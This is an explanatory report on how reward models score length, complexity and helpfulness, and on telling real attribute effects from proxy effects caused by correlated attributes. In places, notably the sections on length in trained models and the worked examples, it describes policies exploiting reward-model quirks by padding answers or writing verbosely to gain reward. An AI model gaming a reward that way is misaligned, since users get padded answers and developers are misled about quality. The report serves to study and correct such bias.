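# Length, complexity and helpfulness in reward-model scores: telling a real attribute effect from a proxy effect

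## What does it mean to say that a reward model rewards an attribute?

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models when they turn a raw language model into an assistant, because no group of people could read and grade every response that training produces. The scores influence what the assistant learns, so people want to know which properties of a response raise them. This report calls these properties attributes and focuses on length, complexity and helpfulness. These attributes tend to occur in the same responses, so long answers may score high on average for reasons that have little to do with length. To test the claim that a model rewards length, we first need to define it precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false.

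### How a reward model gets its scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer added on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. It is trained on comparisons in which annotators (or an automatic judge) pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes these pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" response as the canonical form of the data.

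A formula for paired comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians also use to rank players from match results, connects the scores to the choices. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

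where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and so pushes chosen responses above rejected ones.

The label records which response won but not why, so nothing in this procedure mentions an attribute. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected separate ratings for separate attributes because a model that learns from preferences alone can pick up accidental patterns in the data, such as favoring long but unhelpful answers.

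Developers put the finished model to several uses. They can train a policy, meaning a language model that learns to write responses with high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from that starting point. A cheaper option is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Developers also filter training data with reward models and use them to evaluate other language models. In all of these uses a quirk in the scores can become a quirk in the text that users read, which is the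 practical reason to care about attributes.

### Why there is no zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Take any function $f(x)$ of the prompt and define new rewards $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. The extra term cancels:

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

$r$ and $r'$ predict the same preferences, so no amount of comparison data could favour $r$ over $r'$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt.

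The main uses of the scores don't fix the zero either. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt, and adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change which one it picks. For policy training, Rafailov and colleagues show that $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal policy, because the added term changes the objective by an amount that depends only on the prompts, which the policy doesn't control.

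It follows that "this model penalises long answers" and "this model rewards short answers" state one fact. Suppose a long answer scores 3 and an otherwise identical short one scores 4. Subtract 3.5 from both and the scores become −0.5 and 0.5, which looks like a punishment for the one and a bonus for the other. Subtract 5 and both look like punishments. The only thing that survives is that the short answer scores 1 higher. The word "penalty" suggests some neutral response that the model neither favours nor disfavours, and comparisons supply no such response. (With three or more lengths there is more to describe, since a medium answer could beat both extremes, but this is still a statement about gaps.)

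Because the reward scale has no fixed zero, comparisons across prompts are also limited. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response with a Bradley–Terry reward of 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that a neural network's scores have some structure across prompts, because it scores them all with the same parameters, but can be compared meaningfully only where similar training comparisons link the items.

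The problem does not affect some reward models, because they are trained on ratings rather than comparisons. Wang and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4, then trained the model by regression to predict those ratings. Its scores are anchored to the rating scale and can be compared across prompts. However, a score of zero is the lowest rating, not a neutral point between reward and penalty.

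### Length, complexity and helpfulness as measured quantities

Length is easy to measure because software can count characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and two people who count the same text get the same answer. Verbosity, a related attribute, requires judgment. Under the rating guidelines of Wang and colleagues (2023), it depends on how wordy a response is given what the prompt requested, so two responses of equal length can get different ratings. For example, a response to a yes-or-no question is succinct if it just says "yes" and verbose if it restates the question and explains the answer.

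For complexity, the same guidelines use a scale from 0 to 4. A response at 0 uses language that children can follow, one at 2 suits someone with a high-school education, and one at 4 reads like the professional language of a lawyer, scientist, engineer or doctor. The scale combines how hard the text is to read with how much expertise it took to write. These usually go together, though a good popular-science writer can use a lot of expertise to write something easy to read. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an automatic measure, estimates the US school grade a text is suited to. It can detect difficult language but not expertise.

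Helpfulness can't be counted automatically. On the 0-to-4 scale, 0 means that the response missed the essence of what the user wanted, and 4 means that it fully matches the spirit of the request. Helpfulness is defined relative to the prompt. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring what reward models respond to, gives the example of a recipe, which helps someone who asked about cooking but not someone who asked about history.

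One of the worked examples for annotators shows that one rating can differ between responses while others stay the same. The task is to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences. A response that merely copies the opening sentence gets 0 for helpfulness. Two proper summaries both get 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, but one gets 3 for complexity and the other 2.

The labels aren't equally reliable, however. Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement between annotators with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After they improved the annotation process, but before a final round of filtering, kappa was 0.71 for helpfulness, 0.54 for verbosity and 0.42 for complexity. Part of the gap is probably because complexity ratings are more bunched together, which lowers kappa even when the disagreements are the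 same size. Still, using these labels to split a dataset into "complex" and "simple" responses gives a noisy split.

Helpfulness is the only one of the three attributes that developers want for its own sake. A user who asks for a summary wants a good one, and length or learned vocabulary matters only to the extent that it makes the summary better, which it sometimes does. Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest that people may like long responses because they contain more relevant information, and that complexity matters because people tend to trust experts. A specialist may also need technical terms and caveats.

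Past some point, though, more complexity or verbosity stops helping, and the choices in *HelpSteer2* (Wang et al., 2024) reflect this. The paper ranks responses for training by a "goodness" score that combines their predicted ratings as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no weight on complexity or verbosity. It also trains a policy to write to requested attribute values. The policy gave better responses when the request was 2 for both complexity and verbosity than when it was the maximum of 4, the setting used in the first *HelpSteer* paper.

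### From a difference in averages to an effect

With labelled responses in hand, the obvious test is to average the rewards of the responses that have the attribute, average the rewards of those that lack it, and subtract. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. Let $W=1$ mark a response with the attribute, say a long one, and $W=0$ a response without it, with $n_1$ and $n_0$ responses in the two groups. The naive difference is

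$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}R(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}R(x_i,y_i).$$

A difference in scores between long and short responses describes the dataset, but it doesn't show that the reward model rewards length, because the long responses may differ from the short ones in many other ways. Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem.

The question people usually have in mind concerns a change: if this same response were longer and otherwise identical, how would its reward move? Write $Y(1)$ for the version of a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ for the version without it. The average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical trials, is

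$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

This is the attribute effect, which is what "the model rewards length" should mean. Real datasets contain only one of the two versions of each response, so RATE, Reber and colleagues' method, has a language model write the other.

The average can also run over only part of the data:

$$\text{ATT}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=1\big],$$
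$$\text{ATU}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\mid W=0\big].$$

The ATT (average treatment effect on the treated) covers responses that already have the attribute. For length, it is the average reward that long answers would lose if shortened. The ATU (on the untreated) is the average reward that short answers would gain if lengthened. The two need not match, since a terse answer may gain a lot from a second paragraph while a ten-paragraph answer loses almost nothing by dropping one. Suppose 70% of a dataset is long, with an ATT of 0.2 and an ATU of 1.0. The ATE is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44, which describes neither group well. The ATT is the relevant estimate for someone who plans to trim a wordy policy, and the ATU for someone who worries that a terse policy will learn to pad its answers.

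The ATT also shows exactly where the naive difference goes wrong. For a large dataset,

$$\tau_{\text{naive}}=\text{ATT}+\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(0))\mid W=1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(0))\mid W=0\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is how much higher the long responses would have scored than the short ones if all of them had been short. Because rewards have no fixed zero point, each prompt's scores include an arbitrary offset $f(x)$. The ATT compares two versions of a response to the same prompt, so the offset cancels. The bracketed term compares responses to different prompts, so if long answers come mostly from prompts with high offsets, the naive difference counts those offsets as an effect of length.

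Average scores vary between kinds of prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) compares mean rewards between subsets of prompts for seventeen released scorers. For one, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward-HF, two subsets split by length differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in response quality, but a naive comparison can't show whether it does.

Comparing effects between reward models raises a separate difficulty, since each has its own scale. In examples that Reber and colleagues print, a model named ArmoRM gives two versions of an answer about video games 0.117 and 0.155, while another, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, gives two versions of a film review −7.6 and −5.6. A raw gap of 0.04 and a raw gap of 2 can't sensibly go on the same chart. The standard remedy is Cohen's $d$, which divides a difference in means by the typical spread of the scores:

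$$d=\frac{\bar R_1-\bar R_0}{s},$$

where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. A $d$ of 0.5 means that the groups differ by half a standard deviation. For a standardised treatment effect, the estimated effect takes the place of the difference in means.

A drawback of standardising is that $d$ depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the responses are very similar, $s$ is small and the same raw effect gives a larger $d$. When the data cover many prompts, the prompt offsets also affect $s$, so two reward models that agree on every comparison can have the same ATE but different values of $d$.

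### Confounders, mediators and proxies

Three terms describe how another attribute can get mixed up with length.

A confounder is a factor that influences both the target attribute and the reward. Suppose a dataset combines answers from a strong language model, which writes long and accurate answers, and a weak one, which writes short and sloppy answers. Authorship is then a confounder. The reward model isn't given the authorship, but it responds to accuracy, an off-target attribute that is correlated with length in this dataset. Long answers would therefore score higher even if the reward model were insensitive to length.

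A mediator is a feature through which the target attribute affects the reward. If a writer lengthens an answer by adding a relevant example, and the example raises the reward, the added information is a mediator of the effect of length. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a policy writes more should let the information vary with length, but one who suspects that the model rewards length itself should hold the information fixed and add only padding. "Everything else held fixed" is therefore ambiguous, and two careful people can report different effects of length because they held different things fixed.

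A proxy is an attribute that stands in for another because the two tend to occur together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, in which case length is a proxy for helpfulness. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to use the same proxy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the better responses in the data are highly detailed, a Bradley–Terry model may give detail more weight on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant.

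If a reward model has learned to use length as a stand-in for helpfulness, padding an answer raises its score, and the attribute effect of length is real. A proxy effect is a fault in the measurement. It occurs when length itself does not affect the score, and long answers in the test data score higher only because they happen to be more helpful. The two are easy to confuse because both produce the same positive naive difference between long and short answers, but correcting for length makes sense only if padding raises the score.

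## Why do length, complexity and helpfulness occur together?

The annotation guidelines for one dataset of human preferences illustrate "slightly better" with two answers to a question about photosynthesis (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The first answer takes about 250 words and mentions thylakoid membranes, the Calvin cycle and non-photochemical quenching. The second covers much of the same material in about 120 words, with fewer technical terms. The guidelines prefer the first for its style, formatting and additional facts. A reward model trained on that choice learns only that the longer, more technical and more informative answer was preferred.

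Length, complexity and helpfulness tend to rise together partly because of what a good answer requires, and perhaps also because of how people judge answers.

### What a better answer needs

An answer that covers more of the question usually needs more words. In the HelpSteer2 rating scale, which Wang and colleagues designed, a response gets the top mark for correctness only if it leaves out no necessary detail, so adding a missing detail raises both the mark and the word count. Reber and colleagues discuss how to ask a language model for a more helpful version of a response. One instruction they consider is to add relevant information or clarification, which would almost always make the response longer.

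Expertise affects vocabulary in a similar way. For the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues trained a policy to write at a requested level of complexity and asked it what gravity is. At a low setting, it described a force that pulls things together, keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. At a high setting, it mentioned mass, energy and the curvature of spacetime. The second answer uses harder words because it gives a deeper explanation, and the words would be hard to simplify without changing that explanation.

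Whether the extra length and difficulty help depends on the request. In two worked examples from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the more verbose answer is also rated more complex, but it is rated more helpful in only one of them. In the first example, the user asks a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, 0 for complexity and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 3, 1 and 2. In the second, the user wants a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. A list of twenty items gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for complexity and 4 for verbosity, while a single sentence that blames eczema on a tainted soul gets 1, 2 and 1.

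Length and complexity also don't always increase together. When Wang and colleagues compared six models on the same benchmark questions, Llama 2 Chat wrote the longest answers, about 1,350 characters on average, at a US school grade level of 7.5. A model trained only to imitate example answers wrote less than half as much, but at a slightly higher grade level of 7.9.

### What the HelpSteer ratings show

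The HelpSteer datasets, which a group at NVIDIA released from 2023 onwards, quantify some of these links. In the first two, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer has 37,120 responses, all written by one model, and one annotator rated each. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 responses from several models and some human writers, mostly to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. At least three annotators rated each response.

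Wang and colleagues report the Pearson correlation between each attribute and helpfulness in the two datasets. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
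|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Helpfulness correlates positively but weakly with complexity and length. Verbosity accounts for about 6.5% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer and less than half a percent in HelpSteer2.

In the first dataset, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts helpfulness from the other four attributes, and it explained 73.0% of the variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 percentage points. Longer and more complex answers did get higher helpfulness ratings, but most of that advantage disappears when answers of equal correctness are compared, as one would expect if extra words help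 mainly by supplying content that would otherwise be missing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one annotator gave all five ratings to a response, and a good overall impression could have raised several of them.

The drop in the correlations from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues think complexity and verbosity influenced HelpSteer2's annotators less. They welcome this because a reward model can then learn that long and complex responses aren't much more helpful. They may be right, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The average response grew from 497 to 1,493 characters, so fewer responses were probably too short to be useful. The prompts were different, and the ratings for complexity and verbosity varied less, which by itself lowers a correlation. Noisier labels would also lower it, but they are an unlikely explanation because HelpSteer2 had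 more annotators per response.

These figures are a limited guide to what a reward model could learn from such data, because they pool responses to all prompts, whereas most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Pooling can hide a link between length and helpfulness. If easy questions get short answers that are fully helpful and hard questions get long answers with mistakes, length will look useless for predicting helpfulness overall, even if the longer of two answers to the same question is usually better.

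The other limitation is that the table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness but not the attributes' correlations with each other, so we can't tell from it how closely complexity tracks verbosity. Complexity and verbosity have correlations of 0.24 and 0.26 with helpfulness, so their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.88 to almost 1.

### What annotators do with length and technical language

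Annotators could strengthen the correlation if they take length as a sign of effort, or technical language as a sign of knowledge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. They largely let the crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means, which left room for such assumptions. Roughly twenty people supplied about 80% of the data, so the habits of a few could have shaped the labels.

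Later guidelines are much stricter about verbosity and complexity. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the newest release in the HelpSteer series, has 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 language models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told its annotators that verbosity and complexity should in most cases have no direct effect on which response they prefer. Irrelevant padding counts against coherence, and missing information counts against correctness. A response that is far too technical or too basic for the request also loses marks on one of these two criteria. If two responses tie on everything else, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one.

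An annotator who follows the tie-break rule has a slight preference against length, but longer responses may still win most of that annotator's comparisons because they are more often complete. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to score longer responses higher, even though the annotators were instructed to disfavour length.

Annotators in the two preference datasets also wrote short justifications of their choices. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify those in the 2024 set. It classified 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 23.6% verbosity and only 8.0% complexity. For the 2025 set, they counted keywords instead. Words about verbosity appeared in 31.2% of justifications and words about complexity in 9.2%.

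The exact percentages aren't very reliable. With the same list of keywords, the 2024 paper gives 4.0% for verbosity in the older justifications and the 2025 paper gives 46.5%. In every count, though, verbosity comes up several times as often as complexity. The keywords include "concise" as well as "detailed", so a mention doesn't mean the annotator liked the longer answer.

Stated reasons are weak evidence because people don't always know why they prefer something, and these annotators knew which reasons the guidelines allowed. Experiments that deliberately vary an attribute avoid this problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and gave them to human annotators. They mainly found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of errors and that people preferred the more assertive outputs.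 Overall preference scores also reflected factual accuracy and consistency too little.

This supports the general idea that people can mistake signs of knowledge for knowledge, though the sign here was a confident tone, not hard vocabulary or length. Expert writing often sounds confident, so confidence could also explain an apparent preference for complexity.

### Length in trained models

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett, is an early study of length correlations in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues cite it and later work for a recurring pattern in which learned rewards correlate with length and the resulting policies are verbose. The pattern also appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference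 pairs without a separate reward model.

The HelpSteer papers report response lengths before and after such training, and the results are mixed. In 2023, Wang and colleagues started from a model whose benchmark answers averaged 604 characters. RLHF and DPO on two older preference datasets raised the average by 30 to 38%, to between 788 and 835. In 2024, Wang and colleagues started from a model that averaged 1,514 characters and trained it on HelpSteer2 with rewards that gave verbosity no direct weight. The average barely changed, ending between 1,492 and 1,532. Later that year, Wang and colleagues started from a model that averaged 1,729 characters. Three of the four trained versions gave shorter answers, and the other gave longer ones, averaging 1,843.

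Cleaner labels may explain part of the difference. The later starting models also wrote long answers already, so there was less to gain from writing more. Growth in length doesn't show that a reward model rewards length itself. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's quality scores for the answers rose along with length, from 6.29 to about 7 out of 10. The policies may have learned to include more useful content, or GPT-4 may also have given longer answers higher scores for their length.

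### Why preference data may not settle what is rewarded

Suppose that length $L$ and complexity $C$ are both scored from 1 to 3, and that they have the same value in every response in the training pairs. Consider three reward models. One gives a response the reward $L$, one gives it $C$, and one gives it $2L-C$. When $L=C$, we have $2L-C=2L-L=L$, so all three give every training response the same reward. They rank every pair alike, predict the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and have the same training loss. (It would be enough for the two responses in each pair to differ by the same amount in $L$ as in $C$.)

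The models disagree about responses that break the pattern:

| Response | $L$ | $C$ | Reward $L$ | Reward $C$ | Reward $2L-C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long and complex | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Long and simple | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Short and complex | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

If we hold length fixed and raise complexity by 1, the reward $L$ stays the same, $C$ rises by 1 and $2L-C$ falls by 1. The three rewards fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine whether the attribute effect of complexity is zero, positive or negative. When a long, simple response is compared with a long, complex one, the probability that the simple one wins is 50% under $L$, 12% under $C$ and 88% under $2L-C$.

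More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because every reward of the form $aL+bC$ with $a+b=1$ fits them equally well, including extreme ones like $11L-10C$. Lamparth and colleagues describe the general problem as underdetermination that doesn't depend on sample size: many reward functions explain the same preferences, and a feature that is irrelevant to quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Tien and colleagues, whose 2023 paper they cite, study the problem under the name of causal confusion.

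These rewards fit the data equally well, so something else about the training determines which one the model learns. A simple linear model with a penalty on large weights would learn $0.5L+0.5C$, because that has the smallest sum of squared weights. It would be unlikely to give complexity a negative weight, but the preferences don't support the even split any more than they support the other rewards. In a large neural network, the outcome depends on what the network learned beforehand and on training details that nobody chose with this question in mind.

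Real attributes never match perfectly, so real data contain some evidence, but it may come from very few pairs. Wang and colleagues note as a limitation of HelpSteer2 that some combinations of attributes are rarer than others, and that a model could do well on the common ones and badly on the rest. Imagine 1,000 pairs in which length and complexity match, except for ten that set a long, simple answer against a long, complex one. The simple answer should win about five of the ten if people's choices follow $L$, about one if they follow $C$, and about nine if they follow $2L-C$. A couple of labelling mistakes would make these cases hard to tell apart. The ten pairs are also unlikely to be typical, because long, simple answers come from unusual requests, such as a bedtime story, where people have good reasons to prefer plain language.

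Accuracy on new pairs is a limited check, as an example from HelpSteer2 suggests. To evaluate a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the RewardBench benchmark, Wang and colleagues searched for the best way to combine its five predicted ratings into one score. The search gave complexity a weight of +0.55 and verbosity −0.40. Wang and colleagues later trained two models on the same base, one that predicted all five attributes, with weights again tuned on the benchmark, and one that predicted only helpfulness. The first chose the better response 92.4% of the time and the second 93.0%. Because the score without separate terms for complexity and verbosity was about as accurate as the score with them, accuracy gives little reason to treat those weights as evidence that good answers are complex and concise.

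Even perfect agreement on rankings leaves room for differences in training. The policy that maximises the standard training objective, with drift penalty $\beta$, is

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Doubling all rewards doesn't change any rankings, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from where it started.

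The rewards $L$, $C$ and $2L-C$ differ in more than scale because a policy can write kinds of response that were missing from the training pairs. If best-of-N sampling draws one response of each kind in the table, the two long responses tie for the highest score under $L$, and the two complex ones tie under $C$. Under $2L-C$, the long, simple response scores highest, although annotators never compared that kind of response with any other.

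## Can a penalty on one attribute look like a reward for another?

Yes, it can. Suppose a reward model penalises complexity, but length has no effect on its scores. If long responses in the test data tend to be more complex than short ones, they will score lower on average, and a naive comparison will make the model appear to reward brevity. The size of the error depends on how strongly the model penalises complexity and how closely complexity tracks length in the data.

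### The formula for a proxy effect

Let $A$ and $B$ be two yes/no attributes, each present in half of the responses. $A$ could stand for long (1) or short (0), and $B$ for complex (1) or simple (0). Suppose the reward is a sum,

$$R=c+\alpha A+\beta B+e,$$

where $\alpha$ is the attribute effect of $A$, $\beta$ is the attribute effect of $B$, and $e$ covers everything else about the response and averages zero for every combination of $A$ and $B$. To describe how often the attributes occur together, let

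$$\varphi=P(B=1\mid A=1)-P(B=1\mid A=0).$$

For balanced attributes, $\varphi$ equals the ordinary Pearson correlation. A $\varphi$ of 0.6 means that 80% of long responses are complex, compared with 20% of short ones. The average rewards of the two groups are

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=1]=c+\alpha+\beta\,P(B=1\mid A=1),$$
$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=0]=c+\beta\,P(B=1\mid A=0),$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

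$$\tau_{\text{naive}}=\alpha+\varphi\beta.$$

The naive difference for $A$ is the effect of $A$ plus $\varphi$ times $\beta$, the effect of $B$. Statisticians call the extra term $\varphi\beta$ omitted-variable bias, because the comparison leaves out $B$ and part of its effect is counted as an effect of $A$. The term is zero if $B$ has no effect on the reward or if the two attributes are uncorrelated.

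The formula doesn't need balanced attributes, but without balance $\varphi$ is no longer the correlation and can change when $A$ and $B$ are swapped. Additivity matters more. If the model penalises complexity more in long responses than in short ones, the formula still works, but $\alpha$ becomes the ATT (the average effect of length in responses that are already long) and $\beta$ becomes the effect of complexity in short responses.

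*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) applies omitted-variable bias to text. Its example is machine-generated text with factual errors. If such text also tends to be inflammatory, the measured effect of the errors on readers may include part of the effect of the inflammatory language. The paper distinguishes the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from the isolated effect, which keeps the rest of the text the same on average. In the formula above, $\alpha+\varphi\beta$ is the natural effect and $\alpha$ is the isolated effect.

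### Three illustrative examples

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real reward model. In all three examples, complexity has an effect of −1.

**Apparent reward for brevity.** Length has no effect, and its correlation with complexity is 0.6. The naive length difference is

$$0+0.6\times(-1)=-0.6.$$

If the constant $c$ is zero, long responses have an average reward of −0.8, because 80% of them are complex, and short responses average −0.2. Simplifying a complex answer without changing its length would raise its reward by 1, but halving its length without simplifying it would leave the reward unchanged. A developer who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the model rewards brevity and expect a policy trained on it to write shorter answers.

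**Apparent reward for helpfulness.** Helpfulness has no effect, and its correlation with complexity is −0.4, as it might be in a dataset of beginners' questions, where technical answers often miss what the user needed. The naive helpfulness difference is

$$0+(-0.4)\times(-1)=+0.4.$$

Only 30% of the helpful responses are complex, compared with 70% of the unhelpful ones, so the helpful responses score higher. This error is particularly easy to miss because developers hope to see helpful responses score higher. If the same model scored answers to experts' questions, where the correlation between complexity and helpfulness might be +0.4, the naive difference would be −0.4 and the model would appear to penalize helpfulness. The HelpSteer ratings show a weak positive correlation, so a negative one would probably require a fairly unusual set of prompts.

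**Apparent indifference to length.** Length has an effect of +0.6, and its correlation with complexity is again 0.6. The naive length difference is

$$0.6+0.6\times(-1)=0.$$

The reward for length and the penalty on complexity are both real, but they cancel out in the comparison of long and short responses.

| Response | Share of data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long and complex | 40% | −0.4 |
| Long and simple | 10% | 0.6 |
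| Short and complex | 10% | −1.0 |
| Short and simple | 40% | 0.0 |

Long and short responses both average −0.2, but a long response scores 0.6 higher than a short one of the same complexity. Someone who tests the model for length bias with the naive difference would find none, and a policy could then raise its rewards by padding its answers in plain language. The penalty on complexity also looks smaller than it is, since the naive complexity difference is −1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.64.

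### Two descriptions of one fact, and two different facts

A penalty on length is also a reward for brevity, because rewards have no fixed zero point. In the formula, relabelling the attribute so that $A=1$ means "short" only reverses the signs of $\alpha$, $\varphi$ and the naive difference. The first example may therefore seem to show only that "penalty" and "reward" can describe the same effect.

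A penalty on complexity differs from a reward for brevity in how it affects long, simple responses. A model that only penalises complexity scores a long, simple response as highly as a short, simple one, while a model that only rewards brevity scores the long one lower. The penalty could be mistaken for the reward in the OffsetBias reward model, which Reber and colleagues describe as free of its predecessor's length bias but averse to complexity.

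### When the sign flips

The naive difference has the wrong sign when the proxy effect opposes the real effect and is larger than it. For nonzero effects, this requires

$$|\varphi|>\frac{|\alpha|}{|\beta|}.$$

In the cancellation example, the ratio is 0.6, equal to the correlation. If the correlation were 0.7, the naive length difference would be −0.1, and a model that rewards length would seem to penalise it. If the correlation were 0.5, the difference would be +0.1, which has the right sign but is only a sixth of the real effect.

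A correlation can't exceed 1, so the sign of a naive difference can flip only if the off-target effect is larger than the target effect. If the correlation is weak, it has to be much larger. At 0.2, about the correlation between complexity and helpfulness in the HelpSteer datasets, the effect of complexity would need to be more than five times the effect of helpfulness. Weak correlations are therefore more likely to distort the size of an effect than its direction, unless the target effect is close to zero. With only two attributes, the naive differences can't both have the wrong sign, because each flip requires the other attribute's effect to be larger.

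Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, discusses a case that shows how innocent such data can look. An outcome has correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with two predictors, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. All three numbers are positive, but a regression gives one predictor a negative coefficient. To see why, let the outcome be reward, the stronger predictor length and the weaker one complexity. If only length mattered, complexity would still have a correlation of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with reward. The actual figure is 0.20, so complexity's own contribution must be slightly negative. On a standardised scale, it is

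$$\frac{0.20-0.60\times0.40}{1-0.60^2}\approx-0.06.$$

This contribution is tiny, and a small sampling error could reverse its sign. Still, an attribute can correlate positively with reward without having a positive effect on it, even when all the other correlations are positive.

These calculations assume that someone has identified the off-target attribute, and often nobody has. Lin and colleagues therefore ask how much missing information it would take to overturn an estimate $\hat\tau$. They show that the error is at most $\sigma\nu C_YC_D$. Here $\sigma$ is large when the measured features predict the outcome badly, and $\nu$ is large when those features almost determine whether a text has the attribute. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are the researcher's own assumptions about how much the missing information would explain about the outcome and about which texts have the attribute. The robustness value,

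$$\text{RV}=\frac{|\hat\tau|}{\sigma\nu},$$

is the value of $C_YC_D$ at which an effect of zero becomes possible. A high value means that only a strong omitted attribute could reverse the sign, but the researcher still has to judge whether one exists.

### What a third attribute adds

With three attributes, the naive difference for length contains two proxy effects. Writing $\lambda$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$ for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness,

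$$\tau_{\text{naive}}=\lambda+\varphi_{LC}\,\kappa+\varphi_{LH}\,\eta,$$

where $\varphi_{LC}$ is the correlation of length with complexity and $\varphi_{LH}$ its correlation with helpfulness.

Several off-target effects can together flip the sign of the naive difference, even if each is smaller than the effect of length. If length has an effect of +1 and two other attributes each have an effect of −0.9 and a correlation of 0.6 with length, the naive difference is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) − (0.6 × 0.9) = −0.08.

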